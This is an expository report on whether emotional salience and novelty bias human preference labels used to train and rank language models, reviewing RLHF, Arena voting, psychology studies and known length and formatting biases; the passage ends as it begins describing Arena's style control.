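# Emotional salience and novelty as hidden confounds in human preference data for language models

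## What does a human preference label record, and what can distort it?

A human preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. Developers of large language models collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to train models towards answers that people like and to rank finished models against one another. The person who chooses, here called a *rater*, may be a paid annotator, a visitor to a voting site or an ordinary chatbot user.

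Training and ranking both depend on the chosen answer being, on average, the better one. It often is, but raters also favour answers that are long, neatly formatted or flattering. Researchers have studied those biases for years, but have paid less attention to whether raters favour answers that move or surprise them, for example with a joke or an outrageous opinion. If raters choose such answers regardless of accuracy, and nobody records how moving or surprising the answers were, training data and leaderboards will include that preference as if it were a judgement of quality.

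### From two answers to a trained model

The standard way to train on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates it with a real exchange in which a user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was also the correct one.

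The label from that exchange consists of the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for the choice. The choice may have been due to the correct name, the fuller sentence or the polite caveat, and the data don't show which.

Labels enter training late. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on answers that people have written. Comparisons follow because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for each answer. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

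P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers, and their difference is measured in logits. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins about 73% of the time when it is one logit ahead and about 88% when it is two ahead. Training fits the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only differences count, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. In this basic form, the formula also gives all raters the same scale, as if they differed only by chance.

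In the last stage the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off, which practical training only approximates:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

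Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to the original model's probabilities. Suppose the original model would give two answers equally often, and the reward for one is a logit higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives that answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so training can amplify a small bias in the labels.

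Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known way to do this, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the labels. It is derived from the same two formulas, so the model still learns whatever the labels contain. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace human judgement with an automatic check of the result. Such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style, so Liu and colleagues regard them as a complement to RLHF. Human labels therefore matter most where answers are hardest to test independently.

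### The same votes on a leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models by vote. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and then picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. By June 2026, every major lab used the leaderboard, and Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

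Arena also uses Bradley–Terry, but scores whole models instead of individual answers. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that rates models by Arena's method, a model 100 leaderboard points ahead of another should win 64% of votes. Under Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and Arena reweights the votes so that the choice of pairings does not skew the scores. Since May 2025, the default ranking has also controlled for length and formatting, which Arena calls style control.

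Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 English-language votes from two Arena releases. Voters chose one of the answers in a little over two thirds of cases, declared a tie in 17% and rejected both in 15%. The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't cover the last two outcomes, so analysts must decide how to handle them. Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. They also point out that voting is voluntary, and that people may vote more readily when an answer suits their taste. A visitor may be more likely to vote after an answer that made them laugh than after one that was merely adequate, which would bias the record even if every vote were sincere.

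### What raters may be reporting

A label can also fail to reflect any settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 1 to 100. One rater scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical text differed by 15 points or more, the team judged that 25 involved no real opinion. In another 14, the raters seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. Because these cases were picked for their inconsistency, they can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

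The same paper raises a problem that repeating a question won't reveal. When asked which answer is more helpful, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The second rater will consistently favor warmer answers. An analyst who treats both raters' labels as judgments of how informative the answers are will misinterpret the second rater's labels.

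People's stated priorities are a poor guide to what their ratings record. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with the ratings they then gave. On average, participants put the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100, and that of creative ones at 69.8. Yet length, formatting and refusal language tracked their ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities they had named. Like Chen and colleagues, I would not read this as hypocrisy, because counting features of a text is a crude way to measure how factual it is, and participants who prized a quality did favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. Readers usually have to infer accuracy from cues.

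### Accuracy, emotional salience and novelty

This report distinguishes three traits of an answer. *Accuracy* is the degree to which its claims are true or its advice is sound. *Emotional salience* is how strongly it draws attention by evoking feelings, such as warmth, excitement, humour, outrage or shock. *Novelty* is how unexpected it is to its reader, so a sentence that is novel to a schoolchild may be familiar to a physicist.

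Accuracy, novelty and emotional salience can vary independently. For example, two familiar, unemotional explanations of why the sky is blue are that it reflects the sea, which is wrong, and that air scatters blue light more than red, which is right. Another answer might add that air scatters violet even more strongly, and that the sky looks blue partly because human eyes are less sensitive to violet. That answer is also accurate and unemotional, but it is new to most readers. A writer could express any of these answers with delight or mockery. Some kinds of text do raise two traits at once. A joke, for instance, usually works by surprise, whereas a message of condolence can be moving and entirely predictable. Below, *liveliness* means emotional salience and novelty together.

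### A taste of the rater or a mistake of the analyst

The liveliness of an answer may itself affect whether raters choose it. An experimenter could test this by making an answer livelier, keeping its content fixed, and seeing whether more people choose it. Liveliness becomes a confound when it affects choices and the analyst mistakes that effect for quality. A developer who knows that raters enjoy jokes, and records which answers contain them, does not make this mistake.

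The opposite mistake is also possible. If the more accurate models also write more warmly, warm answers will win often even among raters who don't care about warmth. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) warn that the traits their method associates with winning may not cause raters' choices. They add that a model can still learn those traits from the data.

Statisticians often use "confounding" more narrowly, for a hidden factor that affects both what people see and how they judge it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. People who visit a chatbot for amusement could create the same pattern with playful prompts and playful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models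 on data in which raters judging helpfulness saw only one type of prompt and raters judging harmlessness saw only another. When they swapped the prompts, the models predicted choices correctly less than 55% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Arena's random pairing of models protects against part of this problem, because a voter's tastes cannot determine which models answer, but accuracy and liveliness can still occur together in the answers.

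Raters are sometimes right to prefer a livelier answer. When someone asks for a joke, a funnier answer is better. Someone who writes after a bereavement may want comfort more than information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use brevity to make the general point that no single weight suits every prompt, since the ideal amount of brevity differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing.

Even for factual questions, a better answer can win a rater's vote through the feeling it produces. A clear explanation of a hard idea may please a reader because it is clear and correct, and that pleasure may lead to the vote. In that case, an analyst who compares only equally pleasing answers removes part of the effect of quality. A cheerful opening added to a wrong answer may also please the reader, but the cheer doesn't come from the content. Any correction for liveliness has to distinguish these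 cases, or it will penalise good explanations along with superficial cheer.

### A worked example

Suppose that raters choose between factual answers according to

utility = 1.0 × accuracy + 0.5 × liveliness

with utility in logits and both traits scored in points. The weights are invented for illustration. An accurate but dry answer scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for liveliness, so its utility is 2. A flawed answer scores 1 for accuracy, and the result depends on how lively it is:

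| Liveliness of the flawed answer | Its utility | Share of raters choosing the accurate answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 38% |

Every rater gives a point of accuracy twice the weight of a point of liveliness, so two points of liveliness make up for one point of accuracy. An answer that is one point less accurate but three points livelier wins 62% of the time.

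Suppose two models always answer in these ways, one accurate and dry, the other flawed with a liveliness of 3. A leaderboard would put the lively model half a logit ahead, or about 87 points on Arena's scale. That score correctly predicts votes, but it ranks the models in the wrong order for accuracy. If both were equally lively, the accurate model would lead by a full logit, or about 174 points.

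Leaving out liveliness also distorts predictions about new answers. If every extra point of accuracy in the training data comes with exactly one extra point of liveliness, an analyst who measures only accuracy will conclude that a point of it adds 1.5 logits, because the estimate includes the 0.5 logits that liveliness adds. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The analyst then predicts that 82% of raters will choose the accurate dry answer over the flawed lively one, when only 38% do. A reward model trained on the same labels could fit them equally well by assigning all 1.5 logits to liveliness and none to accuracy. It would then predict that 99% of raters will choose the flawed answer.

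Real traits are rarely perfectly correlated, but even a partial correlation can make a reward model less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated choices using a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two traits in the training data. They then tested the reward models on answers in which the traits tended to diverge. The models predicted 64.5% of choices correctly when the traits were uncorrelated in training, but 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. On answers that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested on similar answers would have noticed little of the problem.

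In principle, the remedy is to measure both traits and estimate their weights together. Fradkin and colleagues do this with Arena votes, using a utility formula that has separate terms for accuracy and for thirteen features of style and tone, and lets the weights differ between prompts and users. A language model scored the answers for accuracy. A second, stronger model put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band of low, middling or high accuracy, so the accuracy term, which matters most, may still contain errors.

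### The main datasets

Most of the evidence on what raters reward comes from a handful of public collections:

- The Arena releases contain prompts, answers and votes from the leaderboard, including sets of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons from 2024 and 2025.
- HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains choices between dialogue answers, with one part judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.
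- PRISM contains ratings of 21 models by 1,500 people from 75 countries, together with surveys of who they are and what they want from an AI.
- MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has four annotators judge each pair of answers, with separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.
- HelpSteer, from the chip company NVIDIA, has annotators score answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
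- Community Alignment offers raters four answers that a single model wrote under an instruction to express diverse values, and some raters explain their choices in writing.
- Stanford Human Preferences infers choices from the votes that Reddit users gave to comments written by other people.

Raters' choices can reveal a preference for a trait only if the paired answers differ in that trait. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers, which came from many models, differ in style, tone and willingness to engage with the prompt. Community Alignment's answers differ more in topic and values, and their style is fairly constant. A weak preference for emotional tone in Community Alignment could therefore mean that raters do not care about tone, or that the paired answers differed little in tone.

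## Why might a rater reward surprise, amusement or provocation?

Psychologists have studied how feelings influence judgement, and how emotion and novelty affect what people notice and share. None of the experiments below used answers from a language model, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference labels. The most relevant ones asked people to evaluate something, which is roughly what a rater does. Others recorded what people shared with friends or strangers, which is a different task from rating. Some of the best-known findings suggest that people prefer the familiar to the new.

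### Feelings as a shortcut to judgement

People often know whether they like something before thinking about it. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) call this quick sense of goodness or badness *affect*. The affect heuristic is the habit of relying on that feeling instead of weighing the evidence. A rater who used it would judge an answer helpful because it felt pleasant.

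The main evidence comes from judgements of risk. People who think a technology is beneficial tend to think it is safe as well, although useful technologies can be dangerous. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suspected that people derive both judgements from one general feeling. They asked 54 psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, including bicycles and nuclear power. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. If hurry makes people rely more on their feelings, the hurried students' ratings of risk and benefit should be more negatively correlated. The average correlation was −0.45 for them and −0.33 for the others, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05, one-tailed), so support for this effect of hurry is weak.

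In a second, more convincing experiment, students read a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, then rated both. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, they lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the paragraph did not mention benefits. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) and found the same pattern, except that reading about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier. They caution that the design doesn't show that feelings are responsible. People may have inferred one attribute from the other.

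If the same thing happens with chatbot answers, a friendly tone will please raters and also make them think the answer is more accurate.

### The Dr Fox lecture

A well-known experiment on lecturing comes closer to the rater's task. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor and introduced him to audiences as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on the mathematics of human behaviour. They had coached him to speak with warmth and humour while filling his talk with invented words, contradictions and non sequiturs. The 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Most rated the lecture favourably, and large majorities said it had stimulated their thinking.

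The experiment had no comparison lecture, so it can't separate the effect of the actor's delivery from that of his impressive credentials. Later researchers varied delivery and content independently. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in *Educational Seduction* (1982). Expressive delivery had a substantial effect on students' ratings of the lecturer but a small one on how much they learned, while the amount of content had a small effect on ratings and a substantial one on learning. Preference labels might likewise reflect a response's delivery more than its substance, which would have to be tested separately.

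In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students, who again rated it highly. But the students did not claim to have learned anything when Peer and Babad asked them directly. They had enjoyed the lecture even though they knew it was empty. Raters might likewise choose an entertaining answer when asked which one they prefer, but a different answer when asked which one taught them more.

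### What people pass on

Most of the evidence on excitement, outrage and surprise comes from studies of what people share. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) draws on 6,956 articles from the New York Times home page in 2008, one in five of which reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Human coders scored a random subset for the emotions each article evoked, and the analysis controlled for length, prominence on the page and other influences.

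An article one standard deviation above average in anger had a 34% higher predicted probability of making the list. The increase was 30% for awe, 21% for anxiety and 14% for surprise, while sadness lowered the probability by 16%. Berger and Milkman attribute this pattern to arousal, a state of bodily activation that makes people more ready to act. Anger and awe raise arousal, while sadness lowers it. Practical usefulness helped as much as awe did, so these readers valued substance too.

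Berger and Milkman also changed the emotion directly in experiments. In one, 49 people read about a sausage company's new spokesperson, who was a farmer in one version and a rabbi in the other. The rabbi version is a joke because the company sells pork. Readers rated their willingness to share the story 2.9 out of 7 for the farmer and 4.0 for the rabbi. In another, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Willingness to share was 3.4 when the airline offered to help pay and 5.7 when its staff seemed indifferent and it refused. The more infuriating version also describes worse conduct, so readers may have wanted to share it as a warning.

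The evidence that arousal itself increases sharing is weaker. In an earlier experiment with 40 students, Berger found that physically aroused students were more willing to share a news article, even though the article had not caused their arousal. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* reports two repetitions, with 111 and 160 students, that found no such effect. Amusing or infuriating content may still spread more widely, but perhaps not because arousal in general makes people share more.

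Provocative answers are often morally charged, and the research on how people respond to moral language is disputed. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. Words that were emotional but not moral had smaller effects, and no effect in the gun control debate.

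Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Before they added control variables, moral-emotional words predicted wider sharing in only two. A meaningless measure, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in each tweet, predicted wider sharing in four. Statistically significant correlations are easy to find in collections this large and irregular.

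*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication by a team that included William Brady and Jay Van Bavel, who both worked on the original study. Across 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with a 15% increase in sharing. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an estimate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. The correlation seems real on average, though smaller than first reported. It is still unclear whether the words cause the sharing, because people choose such words when they already have something shocking to report. The pattern also varies by subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional wording spread widely when users blamed individuals but could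 backfire in other debates.

### Novelty and false news

Surprise is especially relevant to accuracy, because a writer who can make things up can always produce something unexpected. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 retweet chains of stories that fact-checkers had assessed. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after the researchers controlled for the original poster's follower count, activity and account age.

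To test whether novelty could explain the gap, the team sampled the tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the 60 days before retweeting a story. A statistical model described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. A story counted as more novel for a user the further its mixture was from those of the earlier tweets. False stories were more novel by all three distance measures. Replies to them used more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories used more words expressing sadness, joy and trust.

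Vosoughi and colleagues say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets. False stories also differ from true ones in subject and in how frightening or disgusting they are. A later analysis, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), suggests that true and false news spread in similar ways and differ mainly in infectiousness, or how readily each person passes a story on. This makes the finding somewhat more relevant to raters, because it attributes the difference to individual choices rather than the shape of the network.

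### From sharing to rating

People share stories publicly to amuse friends, warn them, or appear well informed. Brady and colleagues found that moral-emotional language about guns and climate change spread more within political camps than between them. A rater choosing between two anonymous answers has no audience, so any part of emotion's effect that depends on impressing others should disappear.

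Although anger can make people share a story, it may lower a rating if the rater is angry with the answer itself. The readers who wanted to share the guitar story were angry with the airline, not with the writer. An answer that denounces a dishonest landlord might please a rater who shares the anger, but one that insults the rater gives them a reason to choose the other answer. People also share things they think are terrible, but they rarely have reason to rate them highly.

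It is safer to guess that raters reward pleasant emotions than that they reward shock or surprise. *Are Emotion-Expressing Messages More Shared on Social Media?* (Chen, Yan and Leach, 2022), a meta-analysis, found larger effects on sharing in studies of positive messages. Warmth and humour also fit the affect heuristic and the Dr Fox results, which concern evaluation rather than sharing. An amusing answer can reasonably be expected to hold a rater's attention and leave a good impression, but it is conjecture that a shocking or merely unexpected answer will win votes.

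### Why raters might prefer the familiar

Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman (2004) argue in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that people like what their minds process easily. In one of their earlier experiments, people saw degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by a briefly flashed outline. They liked a picture more when the outline matched it, which also made the picture easier to recognise. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, found that ease also affects belief. People were somewhat more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text was in a colour that was easy to read against the background than when it was hard to read.

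Familiarity is one source of such ease. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc (1968) showed invented words and Chinese-like characters to people up to 25 times each. The more often people had seen one, the more likely they were to guess that it meant something good. If this extends to prose, raters will favour stock phrases and conventional explanations, including wrong ones. Language model researchers call this preference for predictable text *typicality bias*.

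These findings don't rule out that raters also like surprise. Reber and colleagues propose that ease of processing is most pleasing when it is unexpected, as when a reader suddenly follows an argument that looked difficult. An answer with novel content and familiar wording could then benefit from both.

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking rises with novelty and complexity up to a moderate level, then falls as the material becomes confusing or unpleasant. The evidence is mixed. In *Aesthetic Preference* (1990), Colin Martindale, Kathleen Moore and Jonathan Borkum often found curves of other shapes, and found that meaning mattered more than complexity.

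If Berlyne is right, an analyst can easily miss the effect. Suppose that novelty runs from 0 to 4 and adds

novelty − novelty²/4

logits to an answer's utility. The contribution is 0 at either end and 1 in the middle, so a moderately novel answer beats an otherwise equal answer at either extreme 73% of the time. Yet a straight line fitted to answers spread evenly over the range has a slope of zero. The analyst would report that novelty made no difference.

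### What the rating task adds

If two answers each make five factual claims and each claim takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 20 minutes. Reading both answers takes perhaps two minutes, and by then the rater already knows which was warmer or funnier. An annotator paid by the task loses money by checking, and a visitor to Arena gains little from it. Even a rater who cares most about accuracy may therefore judge the answers on other qualities, such as warmth or humor.

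The worked example in the previous section gave accuracy a weight of 1.0 and liveliness a weight of 0.5. Now suppose that only a fraction *q* of a real difference in accuracy gets through to the rater's impression:

difference in utility = *q* × 1.0 × difference in accuracy + 0.5 × difference in liveliness

Suppose one answer is one point more accurate than its rival but one point less lively. If the rater checks thoroughly (*q* = 1), the accurate answer wins 62% of the time. It wins half the time at *q* = 0.5 and only 43% of the time at *q* = 0.2, although the rater's taste for liveliness is the same in all three cases. A strong effect of tone in preference data may therefore reflect raters' difficulty in judging accuracy rather than indifference to it.

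Displaying answers side by side can also change which one a rater prefers. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked students to imagine buying a music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one of them offered more for the intact dictionary, $24 against $20. Students who saw both offered $27 for the torn one and $19 for the other. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so students who saw one dictionary judged it by its cover, while those who saw both could compare the number of entries.

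Seeing answers side by side could help raters judge accuracy in the same way. In the South African example from the previous section, one answer named Jacob Zuma as president and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa. Someone who read only the first might have accepted it, but a rater who sees both can tell that at least one is wrong and knows exactly what to look up. Comparison helps much less when both answers make the same mistake, or when one makes a false claim on a point that the other never mentions. Hsee's students were also given the number of entries, whereas raters aren't told how many errors an answer contains.

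Comparison also makes differences in tone easier to see. Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) found in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the differences will matter when they later experience just one. A slightly warmer greeting may decide a vote on Arena even though a user who saw only one of the answers would hardly notice the difference.

### What each mechanism predicts

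These accounts overlap, but they make different predictions about preference labels. The table assumes that the paired answers are equally accurate, except in the last row.

| Mechanism | Which answer should win | Where the effect should be largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affect heuristic | The more pleasant one, whether or not it is surprising | Hurried judgements; raters should also score it as more accurate |
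| Arousal | The more amusing, awe-inspiring or infuriating one; sad answers should lose | Strong emotions, pleasant or not |
| Attraction to novelty | The one with less expected content, even in a flat tone | Raters who have not met the information before |
| Fluency and mere exposure | The more familiar and readable one | Hurried judgements and unfamiliar subjects |
| Berlyne's curve | The moderately novel one | Pairs in which one answer is very predictable or very strange |
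| Costly checking | The livelier one, even if it is less accurate | Claims that are slow to verify and that the other answer does not contradict |

Provocative answers can help distinguish between the explanations in the first two rows. An answer that shocks or offends is arousing but unpleasant, so it should win if arousal drives votes and lose if pleasantness does. Jokes can't distinguish between the two because a good joke is both arousing and pleasant.

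An experimenter would have to vary content and wording separately to distinguish the effects of novelty and fluency. A little-known fact in plain language, for example, is novel but easy to read. Measures of how predictable a text is to a language model combine content and wording, so raters could prefer predictable text and still prefer new information.

Researchers can look for the affect heuristic in datasets that score correctness and helpfulness separately, such as HelpSteer. If raters merely enjoy a cheerful tone, it should raise their helpfulness scores but not their correctness scores. If the tone also affects their judgement of the facts, it should raise both.

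The effort of checking is the easiest of these to manipulate. An experimenter could give some raters a verified list of each answer's errors and leave others to find the errors themselves. If the raters with the list choose lively but wrong answers much less often, then raters wanted accuracy but couldn't spot the errors. If they choose those answers just as often, then raters prefer liveliness, and giving them more time to check facts will not change their votes.

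## What do the known biases towards length, formatting and flattery show?

An analyst must rule out the effects of length, formatting and flattery before concluding that people preferred an answer for its warmth or wit. The methods researchers built to measure those three biases would also work for emotional tone, but they have produced little direct evidence about emotion beyond some counts of exclamation marks and an experiment that changed an answer's tone.

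### Length

In AlpacaEval, an automatic test of language models, a model answers 805 prompts and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, itself a version of GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily raise a model's score by asking it for more detail. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

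They then estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, using a regression with three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + prompt term

The model term measures how much better one model is than the other. The prompt term adjusts for prompts that the baseline handles unusually well or badly. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference). Because tanh levels off, the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. After fitting all three terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate from the other two.

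With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The gap between the concise and detailed versions fell from 1.8 to 0.4 logits. The remaining gap may not be bias, since a concise answer may leave out something useful. The ranking of models also moved closer to Arena's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). GPT-4's judgements therefore seem to have favoured length even more than those of Arena's voters. The closer match doesn't show that the corrected scores track accuracy, because those voters also favour long answers and Arena did not yet adjust for length.

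A correction like this creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut answers short whenever the model was doing badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes as much of a poor result as possible to the model term.

Longer answers might win comparisons because readers like length itself, or because longer answers contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measured as conditional entropy. It differs from novelty because it doesn't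 account for what the reader already knows.

To separate the two, they had GPT-4 answer under various instructions and then judge the results against its ordinary answers. Length alone didn't make GPT-4 prefer an answer. Answers repeated three times, which added nothing new, lost more often than they won, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers that covered the topic more thoroughly beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

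Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark with five sets of reference answers: up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. It compares each answer with a reference from the same band. They asked people to judge as well, which makes these figures more useful here than most results from AlpacaEval:

| Instruction given to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | People, reference of similar length | GPT-4 as judge, length removed by regression |
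| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

Matching answers on length cut people's apparent preference for detailed answers over concise ones by more than half, from 2.6 logits to 1.1. Length may still explain some of the remaining preference, because two answers in the same length band could have 60 and 180 words.

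The regression is meant to predict results at equal length, so its estimates should be compared with the length-matched column. Hu and colleagues instead compare them with the human win rates against the usual reference, and conclude from the large differences that the regression is unreliable. Against the length-matched column, the estimates are within six points for the first two instructions and almost ten points off for the third, perhaps because the regression removed some credit that the fuller answers had earned.

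Live voting shows the same bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons shown to people while they use a chatbot. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing in which annotators apply detailed criteria and justify every choice, found almost no such effect, with the longer answer winning 51% of comparisons. The criteria may have reduced the bias, but the answers were also short and differed by only 14 tokens on average, so length had little chance to matter.

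### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted seven features in winning and losing answers: length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks, links, emojis and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". In 49,865 Arena votes, bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers, exclamation marks in 18.5% and 15.8%, and affirmative openings in 7.3% and 6.5%. GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval favoured some of these features more strongly, above all bold text, which appeared in 32.1% of the answers it preferred and 9.3% of those it rejected.

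Of the features in these counts, exclamation marks and a cheerful "Sure" come closest to emotional tone. But the winning answers on Arena were 20% longer, at 192 words against 160, and a longer text has more room for an exclamation mark. If the chance of finding one rises in proportion to length, a rate of 15.8% among the losers would lead us to expect 18.9% among the winners, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues observed. Length alone could therefore explain the whole difference. The same calculation accounts for most of the gap in lists, but less than a third of the gap in bold text.

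Emojis, by contrast, were more common in losing answers (0.62%) than in winning ones (0.07%), which suggests that voters disliked them. But only about 340 answers contained emojis, and a few weak models that happened to use them could have produced the pattern.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 answers with each feature and had automatic judges compare them with answers that lacked it. GPT-4 Turbo chose the answers with exclamation marks 80.5% of the time. One Bradley–Terry reward model chose them only 28.5% of the time, although it chose bold text 95.5% of the time. In the 700,000 comparisons used to train that model, exclamation marks were slightly less common in winning answers than in losing ones (15.4% against 15.9%). The reward model may have amplified this half-point difference into a marked preference against exclamation marks. But the answers came from different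 models and probably differed in other ways too, so something other than the exclamation marks may explain the result.

A further experiment gives firmer evidence that reward models pick up small biases in their training data. The team removed every comparison containing the formatting features from a public dataset, leaving 71,600. A reward model trained on the remainder preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons in which an answer with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. The same proportion of labels favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Nobody ran the experiment with warmth or humour, which are harder for a model to detect than formatting, so a similar number of labels might have less effect.

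Scoring qualities separately does not reliably remove a bias towards formatting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that biases are weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. That holds for bold text and exclamation marks, but lists appeared in 34.2% of the dataset's winning answers and 23.3% of its losing ones, a wider gap than among Arena's voters.

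### How Arena controls for style

By mid-2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, suspected that voters were rewarding presentation. The group wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the adjustment the group made.

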